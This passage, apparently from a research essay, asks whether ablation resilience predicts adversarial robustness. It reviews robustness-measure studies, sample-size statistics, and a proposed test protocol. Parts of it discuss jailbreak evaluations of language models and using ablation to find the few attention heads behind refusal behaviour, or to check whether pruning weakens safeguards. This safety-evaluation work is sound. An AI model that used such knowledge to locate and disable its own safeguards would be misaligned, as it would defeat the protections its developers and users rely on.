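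Its control experiments are worth copying, though. Shuffling the class labels or rewiring the graphs at random made the correlations collapse or reverse. Rewiring would have left the correlations intact if they had come only from crude properties such as the number of links per image.

### A comparison of 1,344 networks

In *Fantastic Robustness Measures*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2023) tested many such measures on the same models. They trained 1,344 CIFAR-10 classifiers with three architectures, four training methods (one ordinary and three adversarial), and various other settings. They report Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings agree on every pair of models, −1 if they disagree on every pair, and 0 if they agree on half.

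Their main target was the robust generalisation gap. An appendix gives the results for robust accuracy on new images, which is what a user cares about:

| Measure | Needs an attack? | τ with the gap | τ with robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | No | −0.03 | 0.02 |
| Size of the input gradient | No | −0.42 | −0.17 |
| Inverse output margin, ordinary images | No | 0.07 | 0.44 |
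| Sharpness, Stutz and colleagues' method | Yes | −0.36 | −0.42 |
| Output margin, attacked images | Yes | 0.79 | 0.60 |

The output margin is the model's lead in probability for the correct class, which differs from the distance an attacker must move the input.

The gap is a poor measure of robustness because a network that fails on every attacked image, whether from the training set or the test set, has a gap of zero. The input gradient was one of the most consistent predictors of the gap, but its τ with robust accuracy was −0.17, so it ranks only about 58% of pairs correctly. In a regression, the input gradient and the loss on attacked training images together explained 91% of the variation in the gap but only 9% in robust accuracy.

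The highest correlations with robust accuracy, about 0.6, all came from measures that Kim and colleagues calculated on attacked images. The best measure that didn't require an attack reached 0.44, which means it ranked 72% of pairs of networks correctly. This measure was the output margin on a network's least certain training images, and surprisingly, networks with smaller margins tended to be more robust. Overfitting may be the reason, since an overfitted network is very confident on images it has already seen.

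Several measures predicted the gap only under certain conditions. Boundary thickness, a variant of the margin, predicted it well for networks with standard adversarial training but not for the whole collection. A measure based on the size of the weights had a τ of 0.37 with the gap within a single architecture but only 0.18 overall, because the architectures have very different ranges of weight sizes. This is Simpson's paradox, where combining groups weakens or reverses a trend found within each one.

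*Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2021) used an even harsher test, which included networks trained on random labels. One adversarial training method reached nearly 100% robust accuracy on the randomly labelled training images, even though the labels taught the network nothing about new images. Several recent complexity measures could not explain the resulting gaps between robust accuracy on training images and on new ones. A useful predictor should at least predict that these networks will do badly on new images.

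### How averages hide failures

Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020) studied ordinary accuracy in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, but their warning about averages also applies to robustness. They changed one setting at a time, such as a network's depth, and tested whether each of 24 measures predicted which version would do better on new data. They trained every version ten times from different random starting points, which gave 100 pairs for each comparison and about 1.6 million evaluations in total.

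Each measure got every pair wrong in at least one comparison. Most measures did well when the amount of training data changed, but nearly all failed when depth or width changed. Dziugaite and colleagues also discarded comparisons in which the difference between the versions was too small to distinguish from noise, which left only 328 of the 4,000 comparisons of width.

A measure that is always right in 90 settings and always wrong in ten others has an average score of 90%, but someone working in one of those ten would do better to choose the opposite of what it recommends. Dziugaite and colleagues therefore score a measure by its worst setting, then look for groups of settings in which it can be trusted. For ablation resilience, this would mean reporting the correlation separately for each architecture and training method, and giving the lowest correlation as much prominence as the average.

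### How many models?

A standard formula gives the number of models needed to detect a correlation r with 80% probability, using the usual 5% significance level:

n ≈ 3 + (2.8/z)², where z = ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)].

Detecting a correlation of 0.3 (z = 0.31) requires about 85 models, and detecting one of 0.5 requires about 29. Che and colleagues' jailbreak comparison used nine models. With that number, the true correlation would have to be about 0.82 to give the same chance of detection.

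These numbers assume independently trained models, which checkpoints from one training run are not.

A large sample does not remove the influence of model size. Suppose that ablation resilience and adversarial robustness correlate at 0.5, and that size correlates at 0.7 with each. The correlation that remains with size held fixed is

(0.5 − 0.7 × 0.7) / (1 − 0.7²) = (0.5 − 0.49) / (1 − 0.49) ≈ 0.02.

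In this case, controlling for model size removes almost all of the correlation between resilience and robustness. Detecting the remainder would take about 20,000 models, and it would be too small to be useful. If size correlated at only 0.5 with each property, the remaining correlation would be 0.33, and resilience would help predict robustness even when size is known. Readers cannot distinguish these two cases if a study reports only the correlation before controlling for size.

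Ordinary accuracy and training method need to be controlled for in the same way. It makes sense to report the results both with and without these controls, because someone who only wants a quick forecast may not care why resilience predicts robustness, but someone who hopes to make models safer by making them more resilient needs to know.

### A fair test of ablation resilience

Many of the image classifiers needed for such a test already exist. Kim and colleagues released their trained networks and code, and their study also used more than 100 models from the public benchmark RobustBench. Researchers could measure ablation resilience in these models instead of training 85 new ones, although many of them share architectures and training recipes. The test is harder to run on language models because few organisations train them from scratch, and versions built on the same base model are not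 independent.

For each model, the researchers would remove a growing share of neurons or attention heads and record the remaining accuracy. They would do this in random order, averaged over several draws, and again with the most important parts first. Repeating both orders with zero, mean and resample ablation would give six curves per model. If the six curves rank the models differently, ablation resilience is not a single property across those models, and its correlation with adversarial robustness will depend on which curve the researchers use.

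Testing six curves also raises the risk of a false positive. If the tests were independent and no real relation existed, there would still be a 26% chance that at least one was significant at the 5% level. The researchers should therefore name their main curve before they see any attack results. Stutz and colleagues' results on changed weights suggest that they should also measure robust accuracy at each stage of removal.

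The attacks must also be strong. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) summarises a checklist by Carlini and colleagues for evaluating a defence properly. The checklist includes using several different attacks, adapting them to the model, and checking that each attack's search has converged. AutoAttack covers variety and convergence, but its settings are fixed, so unusual models still need an attack designed for them.

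Kim and colleagues estimated that running AutoAttack on all their models would take at least a year on six GPUs, so they used a ten-step PGD attack instead. On 30 RobustBench models, the two attacks gave nearly proportional gaps, with two exceptions. AutoAttack, the stronger attack, is feasible for 85 models and would catch such exceptions. A test of language models should use the same harmful requests, limit on attempts and judge for every model.

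A predictor must also work on models its designers did not use to develop it. A 2020 contest on predicting ordinary generalisation, described by Mouton and colleagues, provides a template. It used 550 trained networks in eight groups. Contestants could tune their measures on four groups, but their final scores depended on the other four, which they had not seen. For ablation resilience, researchers might choose the curve and the removal order using convolutional networks, then test the prediction on vision transformers.

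Finally, resilience has to predict robustness better than quicker measures do. Model size, ordinary accuracy and the output margin on ordinary images take almost no effort to measure. A short PGD attack or a few hand-written jailbreaks would be a harder baseline to beat, because attacks often predict one another well, as they did in Che and colleagues' unlearned models. If a brief attack predicts the results of a long one better than hours of ablation do, there is little reason to run the ablations for this purpose.

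### What ablation tests are useful for now

Ablation tests can already help developers find single points of failure, such as a handful of neurons without which a language model stops working or a few attention heads responsible for much of its refusal behavior. They can show whether pruning a model before release would weaken a safeguard. After a successful attack, ablation can help trace which components the attack depended on. Developers can also repeat the tests after each update to see whether a safeguard has come to rely on fewer components.

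They are much less useful for deciding which of two models is safer. Even if resilience and robustness had a correlation of 0.5, the more resilient of two random models would be the more robust one only about two times in three, assuming both properties are normally distributed. With a correlation of 0.02, it would be the more robust one about half the time.

A successful attack gives the developer an input that makes the model fail, which proves the weakness exists and provides a case to test repairs against. A failed attack proves less, since a better one may succeed, but it shows that the model withstood the method tried. An ablation test provides neither kind of evidence, and Srivastava and Panda found that a model can pass an ablation test and still be open to jailbreaks.
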